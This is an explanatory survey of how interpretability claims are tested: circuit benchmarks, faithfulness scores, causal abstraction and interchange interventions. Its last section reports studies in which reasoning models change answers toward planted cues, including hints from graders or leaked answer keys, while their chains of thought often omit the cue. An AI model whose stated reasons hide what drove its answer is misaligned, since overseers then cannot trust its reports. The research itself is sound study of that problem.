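MIB uses four tasks: name completion, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions, which it splits into easy and challenging sets. The explained models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion), all small by late-2026 standards. Every test input has a fixed donor, so all methods face the same replacements. A private test set contains names and objects that are absent from the public data. (A separate track tests claims about which activations carry a particular variable.)

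The most direct way to find a circuit is to replace one edge's signal at a time and record the change in m, but a separate run for every edge is too slow for the larger models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the changes at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each signal. These estimates can be poor when the response isn't linear, so EAP-IG averages the gradients at several points between the donor's inputs or activations and the original's.

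The model distances below are for some of these methods, with lower values better:

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Names, Llama-3.1 | Challenging science, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing edges one at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| EAP-IG, moving the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| EAP-IG, moving the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| EAP with donor activations | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
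| EAP with averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

EAP-IG with moving inputs is the best method on average for both scores. Replacing edges one at a time does badly on Qwen-2.5, although it measures each edge's effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and note that the effects of removing edges individually may not predict the effect of removing many together. Selecting whole components does badly partly because including a component counts as including all its outgoing edges. Donor activations have an advantage over averages because MIB also uses donors in the final test.

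These distances are less impressive than they look. A random ranking gets about 0.75 instead of 1 because faithfulness is always 1 when the circuit is the entire network, and the benchmark interpolates linearly between the last two sizes, 50% and 100% of the edges. Half of the area comes from circuits with more than half the edges, and only a hundredth comes from circuits with less than 1% of them. A method whose circuits recover nothing up to 1% of the edges and everything from 2% upwards would therefore have a model distance of only about 0.015. The score hardly separates methods on the very small circuits that people can hope to understand.

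*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the benchmark, to which three teams submitted eight new methods. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods and reached a performance ratio of 2.43 for GPT-2 on name completion, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with moving inputs. Another dropped edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. Its model distances on name completion were 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.01 for Qwen-2.5, but its distance for Llama-3.1 on the colour questions was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner.

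### Networks with planted circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary network, so a high score cannot confirm that a method has found it. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to contain circuits that they chose in advance. Eighty-five carry out short programs, and one performs a simplified version of name completion. A tool called Tracr can compile such programs directly into a network's weights, but most of the resulting weights are zero, unlike those of a normally trained network.

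Gupta and colleagues instead assign each step of the program to a component and train the network with three penalties. The first applies when the network gives a wrong answer. The second applies when copying a donor's activations into an assigned component doesn't produce the output the program predicts. The third applies when copying them into an unassigned component changes the output.

The third penalty is new, and it covers a case the first two miss. For example, a network might be meant to compute 3x + 2, with one component assigned to compute 3x and two unassigned components that output x and 2 − x. The total is correct, and swapping in a donor's value for the assigned component also gives the correct result, so the first two penalties are zero. But swapping either unassigned component alone changes the total. Training with the third penalty removes such hidden contributions, at least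 on inputs like those in the training data. The 16 networks in the main evaluation reached 100% on both swapping tests.

Gupta and colleagues then tested which discovery methods recover the planted circuits. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time if doing so barely changes the output, did clearly better than a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly.

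MIB includes one network of this kind, and scores each method by the chance that it ranks a random edge in the planted circuit above a random edge outside it. Guessing would score 0.5. EAP-IG with moving activations scores 0.81. Information flow routes, which does badly in the table above, scores 0.71, the same as EAP-IG with moving inputs. Replacing edges one at a time scores only 0.28, although it had the lowest model distance on GPT-2. One small network is weak evidence, but these results suggest that a method can be good at preserving behaviour and bad at finding the intended edges, or the reverse.

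### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether it picks the better of two circuits of the same size. Their faithfulness score compares the circuit's probabilities for all possible outputs with the intact network's, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. To measure behaviour, they count how often the circuit gives the same answer as the intact network on 100 new prompts, with three donors each. For one task, completing a range of years, they count valid answers instead. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness does worse on this behavioural measure.

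They ran four discovery methods 30 times on each of 14 tasks. Ten tasks came from InterpBench, and the other four, including name completion, had circuits that people had worked out in earlier studies. For those four, the table gives the share of misranked pairs, with the average loss in percentage points on the yardstick in brackets:

| Discovery method | Donor activations | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
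| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP (learns which edges to keep) | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

With donor activations, faithfulness favoured the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, but the average loss was at most two points. One point is three answers out of 300 on a task with one answer per prompt, so many of these pairs were nearly tied and some of the reversals may be sampling noise. But when Geng and colleagues made circuits by randomly swapping edges in and out of the known circuit for the year task, faithfulness measured with zeros misranked 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. Changing the formula doesn't solve the problem, because scores based on logits and scores based on probabilities had similar error rates with donor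 activations.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit keep computing, but some of their inputs now come from another sentence, an average or nothing at all. A circuit can score well because it performs well on these unusual inputs rather than because it does what the intact network does. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the loss was at least half a point and the misranking held up on new prompts. For each pair, they tried up to 50 ways of restoring some of the excluded signals to their values in the intact network. In 96 pairs, at least one restoration reversed the ranking on both the prompts used for the search and new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded connections was enough.

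This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the misranking. It doesn't provide a corrected score, because the search was specifically for restorations that favoured the better circuit, and a restored signal can supply information that the circuit doesn't compute itself.

The yardstick also runs each circuit with donor activations in place of the excluded signals, a limitation that Geng and colleagues acknowledge in part. "Worse" therefore means worse at matching the network's answers under donor replacement. In the donor column, both measures come from the same kind of run, so misranking there means that comparing probabilities on one set of prompts ranks the circuits differently from comparing answers on another. The higher misranking rates for averages and zeros show that these replacements produce different rankings from donor activations, but not that the donor rankings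 are correct.

Matching the network's answers more often also doesn't show that a circuit is the true mechanism. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits from EAP-IG matched the network's answers more often on average than the planted circuit of the same size, for example 100% against 97.8%. The results show that the choice between two circuits can depend on what replaces the rest of the network and on the formula for faithfulness, so a small lead in faithfulness is a weak reason to prefer one circuit.

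### Whether the circuit belongs to the task

A circuit that passes these tests may still reveal little about how the model performs a particular task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) proposes two further checks. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same parts matter on different examples of the task, and specific if removing it harms that task more than removing another task's circuit does.

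For each of 1,000 examples, they find a circuit made up of the 10% of parts with the highest importance scores. The task's circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of these circuits. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If an example's circuit has 20 parts and 17 of them are in the task's circuit, the example scores 85%. To measure specificity, they set a circuit's activations to zero and record how much accuracy falls. If removing the circuit for addition lowers accuracy on addition by 40 points, and removing the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 35 on average, the specificity gap is 5 points.

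Across six tasks and five models, the results depended on what counts as a part. The figures here are for EAP-IG:

| Parts of the circuit | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons in MLP blocks | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of whole components were stable but almost interchangeable between tasks, mainly because they shared the same MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Removing these shared components does little to show which parts of the network are specific to one task. Circuits of neurons were specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. Name completion was an exception, since removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

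Component circuits can be correct despite their low specificity, because a model may well use the same general-purpose mechanisms for many tasks, a possibility Li and Subramani consider. So a large fall in accuracy after removing a circuit is poor evidence that the circuit is specific to the task, unless removing other tasks' circuits reduces accuracy less. The circuits also depend on the discovery method. Two methods' component circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average (shared parts divided by all parts in either circuit), while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

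A circuit may not work on other versions of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports results for name-completion circuits that contain 5% of GPT-2's edges. A circuit that EAP found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. Because the circuit was already poor on sentences with two people, the result is better evidence that the circuit is unreliable than that GPT-2 uses different mechanisms for the two versions.

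Sheng and Fu show that claims about two networks sharing a circuit are similarly fragile. They trained transformers to predict steps in short logical proofs and compared the circuits of an ordinary network and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. The top ten attention heads in the two circuits seemed to overlap heavily. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random instead of by a fixed rule. The overlap in groups of connections was low throughout.

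They also found a more specific circuit than Li and Subramani's component circuits. Some components appeared in the circuits for proofs that combine several rules but not in those for the individual rules. Removing these components from a network with mostly zero weights reduced accuracy on the combined proofs but largely preserved it on the single-rule proofs. Small networks with a narrow task may be easier to divide up than general language models.

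With so many properties to check, researchers have no common standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026), still proposed its own framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms.

### How certain a score is

All of these scores are averages over a sample of prompts and interventions. Researchers often watch a score as it comes in and stop when it looks good, or test many circuits and report the best. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for either practice. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides bounds that remain valid however often the researcher checks the score.

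For a score between 0 and 1 and a number of runs n fixed in advance, a standard bound puts the true average within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the measured one, where δ is the accepted chance of error. With n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.030. To allow for looking after every run, Asiaee divides the 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points, using 6δ/(π²n²) at run n. These shares add up to δ, and the bound at 2,000 runs widens to 0.070.

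Another method narrows the bound further. For each candidate value of the true average, it tracks the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets against that value, and rules the value out once the gambler's money has grown twentyfold. It rules out wrong values quickly when the scores vary little. On GPT-2's name-completion circuits, the bound at 2,000 runs was about 0.005. For a circuit of 13 heads, it took 102 runs to certify an average score of at least 0.90, and 357 to certify at least 0.95.

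Unlike MIB's faithfulness, the score in this experiment doesn't require the circuit to compute its activations from partly replaced inputs. Asiaee runs the network on an altered prompt and copies in the circuit's activations from the original prompt. A circuit of three heads recovered 96.4% of the original preference for the right name. These heads sit near the end of the process and copy the chosen name to the output, so their activations already reflect what earlier components computed. The result shows that the three heads carry the answer, but not that they can work it out alone. The score also caps recovery at 100%, which hides overshooting.

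The same approach could help with the near ties in Geng and colleagues' pairs. A researcher would run both circuits on the same prompts and donors and bound the difference between their scores, which usually varies less than either score. Someone who picks the best of 20 circuits can divide the accepted chance of error by 20. Researchers can also run more of the interventions that seem likely to fail, provided they give those runs less weight in the average.

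A certificate covers only the kinds of interventions sampled to produce it. In a test on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, Asiaee kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer and compared the reduced network with the original while swapping in activations from other images. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99.0% of the time, and 64 runs were enough to certify at least 90% agreement. When the chance was 50%, they agreed only 68.9% of the time. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention strengths because the statistics don't determine which strength is right.

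## Testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter for a task, but not what those parts compute. Researchers often want to claim more, for example that a language model adds two numbers by carrying the one. To test such a claim, they make matching changes to the network and to the algorithm, and check whether the two still give the same answers.

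### When an algorithm describes a network

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) base such tests on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network's low-level workings.

The theory treats the algorithm as a small structural causal model, with one equation per step. Let τ be a translation from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and let ω match each intervention i on the network with an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

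τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

for every intervention in an agreed set. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a puzzle that psychologists give to children and apes. It shows two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In a small network built by hand, one unit computes x₁ − x₂ for the first pair and another computes x₂ − x₁, with negative results set to zero. Their values are (0, 0) if the pair matches, and something like (3, 0) or (0, 7) if it doesn't. The translation turns (0, 0) into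 "same" and everything else into "different". This discards the size of the difference, but the final answer doesn't depend on it.

### Swapping the carry

Writing out the translation would be very hard for a large network, so most tests avoid it. An interchange intervention replaces some of the network's activations with those from a donor input, as in the circuit tests, and sets the matching variable in the algorithm to its value for the same input.

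Mueller and colleagues give an example from the part of MIB that tests claims about variables. The base input is 17 + 25 and the donor is 30 + 47. The proposed algorithm for adding two-digit numbers is

carry = 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more, otherwise 0;

last digit = the last digit of that sum;

leading digits = carry + the sum of the tens digits.

In the base calculation, 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1, the last digit is 2 and the leading digit is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, which gives 42. In the donor calculation, the ones digits add up to 7, so the carry is 0. Replacing the base's carry with the donor's reduces the leading digit to 3, so the algorithm gives 32.

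The tester then runs the network on 30 + 47, records the features that supposedly hold the carry, and copies them into the network while it processes 17 + 25. An output of 32 supports the claim. If the output is still 42, the swap had no effect, perhaps because the network has no carry or keeps it somewhere else. An output of 37 would suggest that the copied features also contain the last digit of the answer to 30 + 47, and an output of 77 would suggest that they contain the whole answer.

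Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the two outputs agree:

accuracy = (swaps after which the network's output equals the algorithm's) / (all swaps).

How good a score is depends on the donors. In half of MIB's addition tests, the donor is a random sum. It has the same carry as the base about half the time, and in those cases the swap should not change the answer. In the other half of the tests, the swap should always change the answer. An intervention with no effect would therefore score about 25%.

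An intervention can also pass the test by copying too much from the donor. One of MIB's pairs has the base 17 + 75 and the donor 11 + 71. With the donor's carry, the algorithm gives 82 instead of 92, but 82 is also the donor's answer. If all the pairs in that half of the test work this way, features that contain the donor's whole answer would score about 50%. MIB also leaves out inputs that the model gets wrong, so its scores don't show whether the algorithm explains the model's mistakes.

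Even 100% accuracy does not prove that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network, because the test compares only the final outputs. Erik, who compared several of these tests in an Alignment Forum post, gives the extreme example of a network whose output never changes. Any algorithm with the same constant output would pass the test, regardless of its intermediate steps.

### Finding the features that hold a variable

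*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement between the outputs also doesn't determine where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. To specify this, researchers need an alignment, which assigns each variable its own part of the network.

Individual neurons are often the wrong parts to match to an algorithm's variables, because trained networks tend to spread a variable over many neurons that also hold other information. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network trained on the puzzle about pairs. An earlier study found no match between the algorithm's variables and groups of neurons in this network, but a match appeared once researchers rotated the activations so that each new coordinate was a mixture of neurons.

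For example, suppose the carry depends on the sum of two neurons' values, and their difference holds something else. The values are 3 and 1 for the base input (sum 4, difference 2) and 0 and 2 for the donor (sum 2, difference −2). Replacing only the base's sum with the donor's leaves the difference at 2, so the neurons' values become 2 and 0. The carry now has its donor value, although neither neuron does.

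Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation, adjusting it until swapping a few of the new coordinates makes the network give the algorithm's answers as often as possible. The other methods in MIB start with a fixed set of features and learn only a mask that selects which ones to swap. The features may be the ordinary dimensions of the activations or their principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. They may also come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a very large set. The crudest method swaps the whole activation vector.

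MIB also tests variables from tasks other than addition with a carry. To answer its multiple-choice questions, the model supposedly finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. A donor question can distinguish these two steps. Suppose the base question has options A to D and the right answer is D, while the donor question has options P to S and the right answer is Q, the second option. Replacing the base question's position with the donor's should change the answer to B, while replacing the letter should change it to Q. In another task, about cities, replacing only the country of Paris with that of Tokyo should change the model's answer for the country to Japan but leave its answer for the continent as Europe.

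Arad and colleagues report these results for Llama-3.1 on the private test set. Each figure is the accuracy in per cent averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Features swapped | Position of answer | Carry | Country of city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rotation (DAS) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) |
| Masked ordinary dimensions | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) |
| Masked principal components | 53 (74) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) |
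| Masked sparse autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) |
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) |
| DAS with a simple non-linear function | not submitted | 53 (65) | 70 (79) |
| DAS with a small non-linear network | 81 (94) | not submitted | 70 (78) |

The evidence for the position variable is good. DAS did best among the original methods, as expected, since it is the only one that uses the algorithm to learn the features.

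The evidence for the carry is weak. In Gemma-2, all five original methods average between 29% and 33%, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance. They see only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1, whose average of 54% is not far above what copying whole answers might achieve. A two-digit number is one token in Llama-3.1 and two in Gemma-2, which may explain the difference. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that the methods tested can't find.

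The scores for countries are also less impressive than they look, because half of the swaps should change the answer and half should not. An intervention that changes nothing would therefore score about 50%, as would one that replaces everything about the city, and DAS scored only a little higher, at 58%.

Sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary dimensions on all three variables in the table, and Mueller and colleagues found a similar pattern across the benchmark. This counts against using sparse autoencoder features to locate a variable the researcher has already specified. The test used publicly released autoencoders and did not examine whether their features can suggest variables that nobody had thought of.

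### Causal scrubbing and the quality of edits

Causal scrubbing, a related test from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses only swaps that should leave the answer unchanged. If a component holds only the carry, its activations for 17 + 25 should be interchangeable with those for 38 + 46, because both sums carry a one. The tester makes many such swaps, replaces the activations of supposedly irrelevant components with those from random inputs, and checks whether the network performs as well as before. The full procedure also makes a separate copy of a component for each path through it, so a single run can mix more inputs than an ordinary interchange intervention.

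According to Erik, causal scrubbing and interchange interventions each accept some explanations that the other rejects. Causal scrubbing compares averages over many inputs, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. It can also miss a superfluous part of an explanation. For example, an explanation might correctly include the components that compute the answer, but also claim that the answer depends on a carry in a component that the network ignores. Scrubbing the ignored component changes nothing, which is consistent with the explanation. An interchange intervention with a different carry would reveal the mistake, because the answer should change if the explanation is right, but it doesn't.

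Both tests rely on edits that change the intended variable completely and change nothing else. *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods* calls these requirements completeness and selectivity. It examines methods that train a classifier to detect a property in the activations, then use it to edit that property. It found a trade-off between the two requirements, and no method consistently met both. Edits that erase a property were also far less complete than edits that give it a different value, which is a reason to use donors.

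A poor edit can make a correct algorithm look wrong. If a swap replaces only part of the carry, the network may still output 42, and if it also changes the last digit, the output may be 37. Low interchange accuracy is therefore evidence against the combination of algorithm, location and edit, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong.

### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

A successful swap can also mislead. Swapping a subspace can produce the predicted answer through a normally dormant pathway, which Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) called an "interpretability illusion".

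A network with three units can show how this happens. Units 1 and 3 both hold the input x, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is

unit 3 + 2 × unit 2,

so the network ignores unit 1 and outputs x. The units are (1, 0, 1) for a base input of 1, and (5, 0, 5) for a donor of 5. Now swap the average of units 1 and 2 without changing the difference between them. The average rises from 0.5 to 2.5, which adds 2 to each unit and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, exactly the donor's answer.

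The network gets x from unit 3, which the swap did not change, although the result suggests that it stores x in the swapped direction. The swap used information from a unit that has no effect to activate a unit that is normally inactive. A method like DAS, which searches for any direction that gives the right answers, could easily find this direction.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that sensible explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. Their objection is reasonable, because a learned direction rarely lines up exactly with what later layers use, and so usually contains some part that has no effect. Containing such a part shouldn't be enough to reject an explanation.

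A more specific check is to copy the parts of a swap separately. In the three-unit network, copying only unit 1 or only unit 2 from the donor leaves the output at 1. If the part that later layers use has no effect by itself but the combined swap does, the swap is probably creating a signal that the network doesn't normally produce.

### Several algorithms for one network

Passing the test also doesn't single out one algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites Méloux and colleagues (2025), who show that many algorithms can match the same network.

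Matching more than one algorithm is sometimes harmless. For the puzzle about pairs, one algorithm checks both pairs and compares the results, while another checks only the left pair and does everything else in a single step. A network could match both because the second algorithm just leaves out a detail of the first.

Other matches between a system and an algorithm are harder to accept. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a system that stores whether the first pair matches and what the final answer is, but never stores whether the second pair matches. The missing result follows from the other two. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is "yes", the second pair must match. With a suitable translation, this system counts as carrying out the algorithm that checks both pairs. But the intervention is more complicated, because to change the result for the first pair while keeping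 the result for the second, the researcher must also rewrite the step that computes the final answer.

Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that whether a system carries out an algorithm depends on which translations we allow, and that we should choose these based on what we want from the explanation. They also doubt that the closest match is always the best explanation. If a network solves the puzzle except for one odd mistake, an algorithm with the same mistake matches the network perfectly. The simpler algorithm without the mistake may still explain more, because it lets us say that the network wrongly represented two different objects as the same.

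### Maps powerful enough to fit anything

Sutter and colleagues took the question of allowed translations to its limit. DAS uses a linear map from the network's activations to the features it swaps. The general theory also permits non-linear maps, as long as they are invertible. Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no other restriction on the map, any network matches any algorithm for the task, given five assumptions:

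- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as they do for text.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions whose values come from real inputs, as in the tests above. The rough intuition is that a sufficiently complicated map can itself perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Because every input produces unique activations, the map can identify the base and donor inputs, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and output activations that make the network give that answer.

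The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost always holds for untrained transformers if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

The theorem only proves that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They used the name-completion task and Pythia, a family of language models saved at many points during training. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in untrained models with random weights. The map also matched the algorithm, less accurately, to fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network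 solves the task.

A small network for the puzzle about pairs gave similar results. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, it did not. The most complex map reached more than 80% accuracy on an untrained network, although the puzzle has only two possible answers.

The one notable failure was an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. It stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, and further experiments suggested that this was because the non-linear map was too small. The claim about "any algorithm" therefore describes what is possible with unlimited maps, and a particular map of limited size can still fail.

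### Linear maps, unseen inputs and untrained networks

Restricting the map to linear functions removes most of this freedom. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance and approached 100% only at the end of training. Only the linear map's accuracy is therefore evidence of what the model has learned.

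Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that a linear map is also a sensible restriction if later parts of the network can easily use information stored linearly. But they describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store some information differently, using a vector's direction for the symbol and its size for the symbol's position. A linear test may miss a variable stored this way, so the low scores for the carry don't prove that Llama-3.1 lacks one.

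Researchers haven't settled how often this matters for large language models. In August 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues cite what they consider strong evidence of non-linear encoding in neural networks more generally. They think their Pythia results intuitively favour linear representations, but admit they can't justify this formally. In some cases even the linear map was more accurate than the model, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task.

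Testing on new inputs helps because a map that has memorised its training data should fail on them. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map had low accuracy on the name-completion task. Their main experiments also used new examples, but these did not expose the problem. A useful test set therefore has to differ from the training data in a way that matters for the task, such as by using new names or numbers.

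Another control is to fit the same kind of map, with the same data, to an untrained network with random weights and compare the accuracies. If both reach 100%, as with the non-linear maps for Pythia, the result is not evidence of what the trained network has learned. A large gap shows that the map depends on something the network learned in training, though this may not be the proposed variable. Linear maps need this control too, because earlier studies sometimes found above-chance accuracy in random models.

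The last two methods in the table of MIB results need these checks. Both add non-linear functions to DAS, and their gain of 12 points for countries is large. But Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls. The simpler method did about as well as the more flexible one, so the gain doesn't seem to require the extra flexibility. This is mildly reassuring, but comparing trained and untrained models would give much stronger evidence.

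### From a successful swap to a claim about the mechanism

If an alignment passed all these checks, the reasoning of Joshi and colleagues would support the claim that swapping the features aligned with the carry changes Llama-3.1's answers to two-digit sums as the algorithm predicts. The claim "Llama-3.1 adds by carrying the one" is broader, because it implies that the model normally relies on these features and uses the same mechanism for other sums.

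As with circuits, evidence that a component is sufficient does not show that it is necessary. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim about a specific input. They recommend testing in both directions, by restoring the component's normal signal in a disrupted run and by disrupting that signal in a normal run. They think this narrows the gap between showing sufficiency and showing necessity but does not close it.

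The same caution applies to steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations to make it more polite or more likely to refuse. Successful steering shows that the direction can control the behaviour, but the model may not normally use that direction to produce the behaviour, and the direction may combine several concepts. Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the effect carries over to other kinds of prompts, is specific to the concept, and combines with the model's other computations as a causal abstraction predicts.

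More experiments of the same kind may not settle such questions. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to telling a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one, which can be done with a magnet but not by repeatedly looking at the filings or weighing them. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the test inputs, a researcher can't tell which of the two a feature represents by adding more of those inputs. The researcher needs inputs in which only one of them changes.

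Some researchers would judge interpretability methods by whether they succeed on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would do well on that task but fail in real use. They accept that different uses need different amounts of detail. Classifying prompts into two groups requires only features that keep the groups separable. Steering requires the right subspace, and editing a model's knowledge requires telling apart the individual elements within it.

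## Testing the reasons language models give for their answers

A language model can give reasons before its answer, in a step-by-step chain of thought, or afterwards, when a user asks for an explanation. In both cases, a stated reason is a causal claim. If a model recommends a job applicant "because of her experience", less experience should make the recommendation less likely, and details the explanation doesn't mention should make little difference.

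### Planting a cue

The best-known test adds something to the prompt to influence the model's answer, then checks whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using prompts that favoured a particular answer, for example because a supposed expert had suggested it. The models' answers shifted towards the favoured option, but their chains of thought didn't mention the cause.

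Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. For each model and each of 498 multiple-choice questions, the procedure was:

1. Ask the question without a cue and record the answer.
2. Choose a wrong option at random as the target, and ask again with a cue that points to it.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changed to the target.
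4. Ask another language model, the judge, whether the chain of thought relies on the cue.

The score is

faithfulness rate = (changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue) / (all answers that changed to the target).

If a cue moves 100 answers to the target and the reasoning acknowledges the cue in 70 of them, the acknowledgment rate is 70%. The rate excludes questions where the cue had no effect.

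In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found an overall rate of 69.7%, with a range from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier rate. Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge defined acknowledgement more broadly. Rates from different studies are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

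The choice of judge also matters within Young's study. His main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether the reasoning depended on the cue. An alternative procedure first searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| What the cue indicates about the target answer | Changed answers | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, word search first |
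|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata list it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody found it by unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor cue has the second-lowest acknowledgement rate under one procedure and the highest under the other. This is likely because a model can mention the professor's opinion in its reasoning, appear to work out the answer independently and still choose the professor's option. A word search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for signs that the answer depended on the opinion may not. Young's finding that models acknowledge social pressure less often than rule-breaking cues therefore depends on what counts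 as an acknowledgement.

Some of the answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the cue. Young asked each question without a cue only once, so we don't know how often answers change by chance. This matters mainly for cues that moved few answers, such as the cue about an earlier conversation, which moved 11%, and a sixth cue, which put the target first in the list of options and moved 3%. A chance change to the target would count as unfaithful even though there was no influence to report.

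Readers learn much less from the final answer alone than from the reasoning. A rough word search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they recognise, but the models were instructed only to select an answer, not to list what had influenced it.

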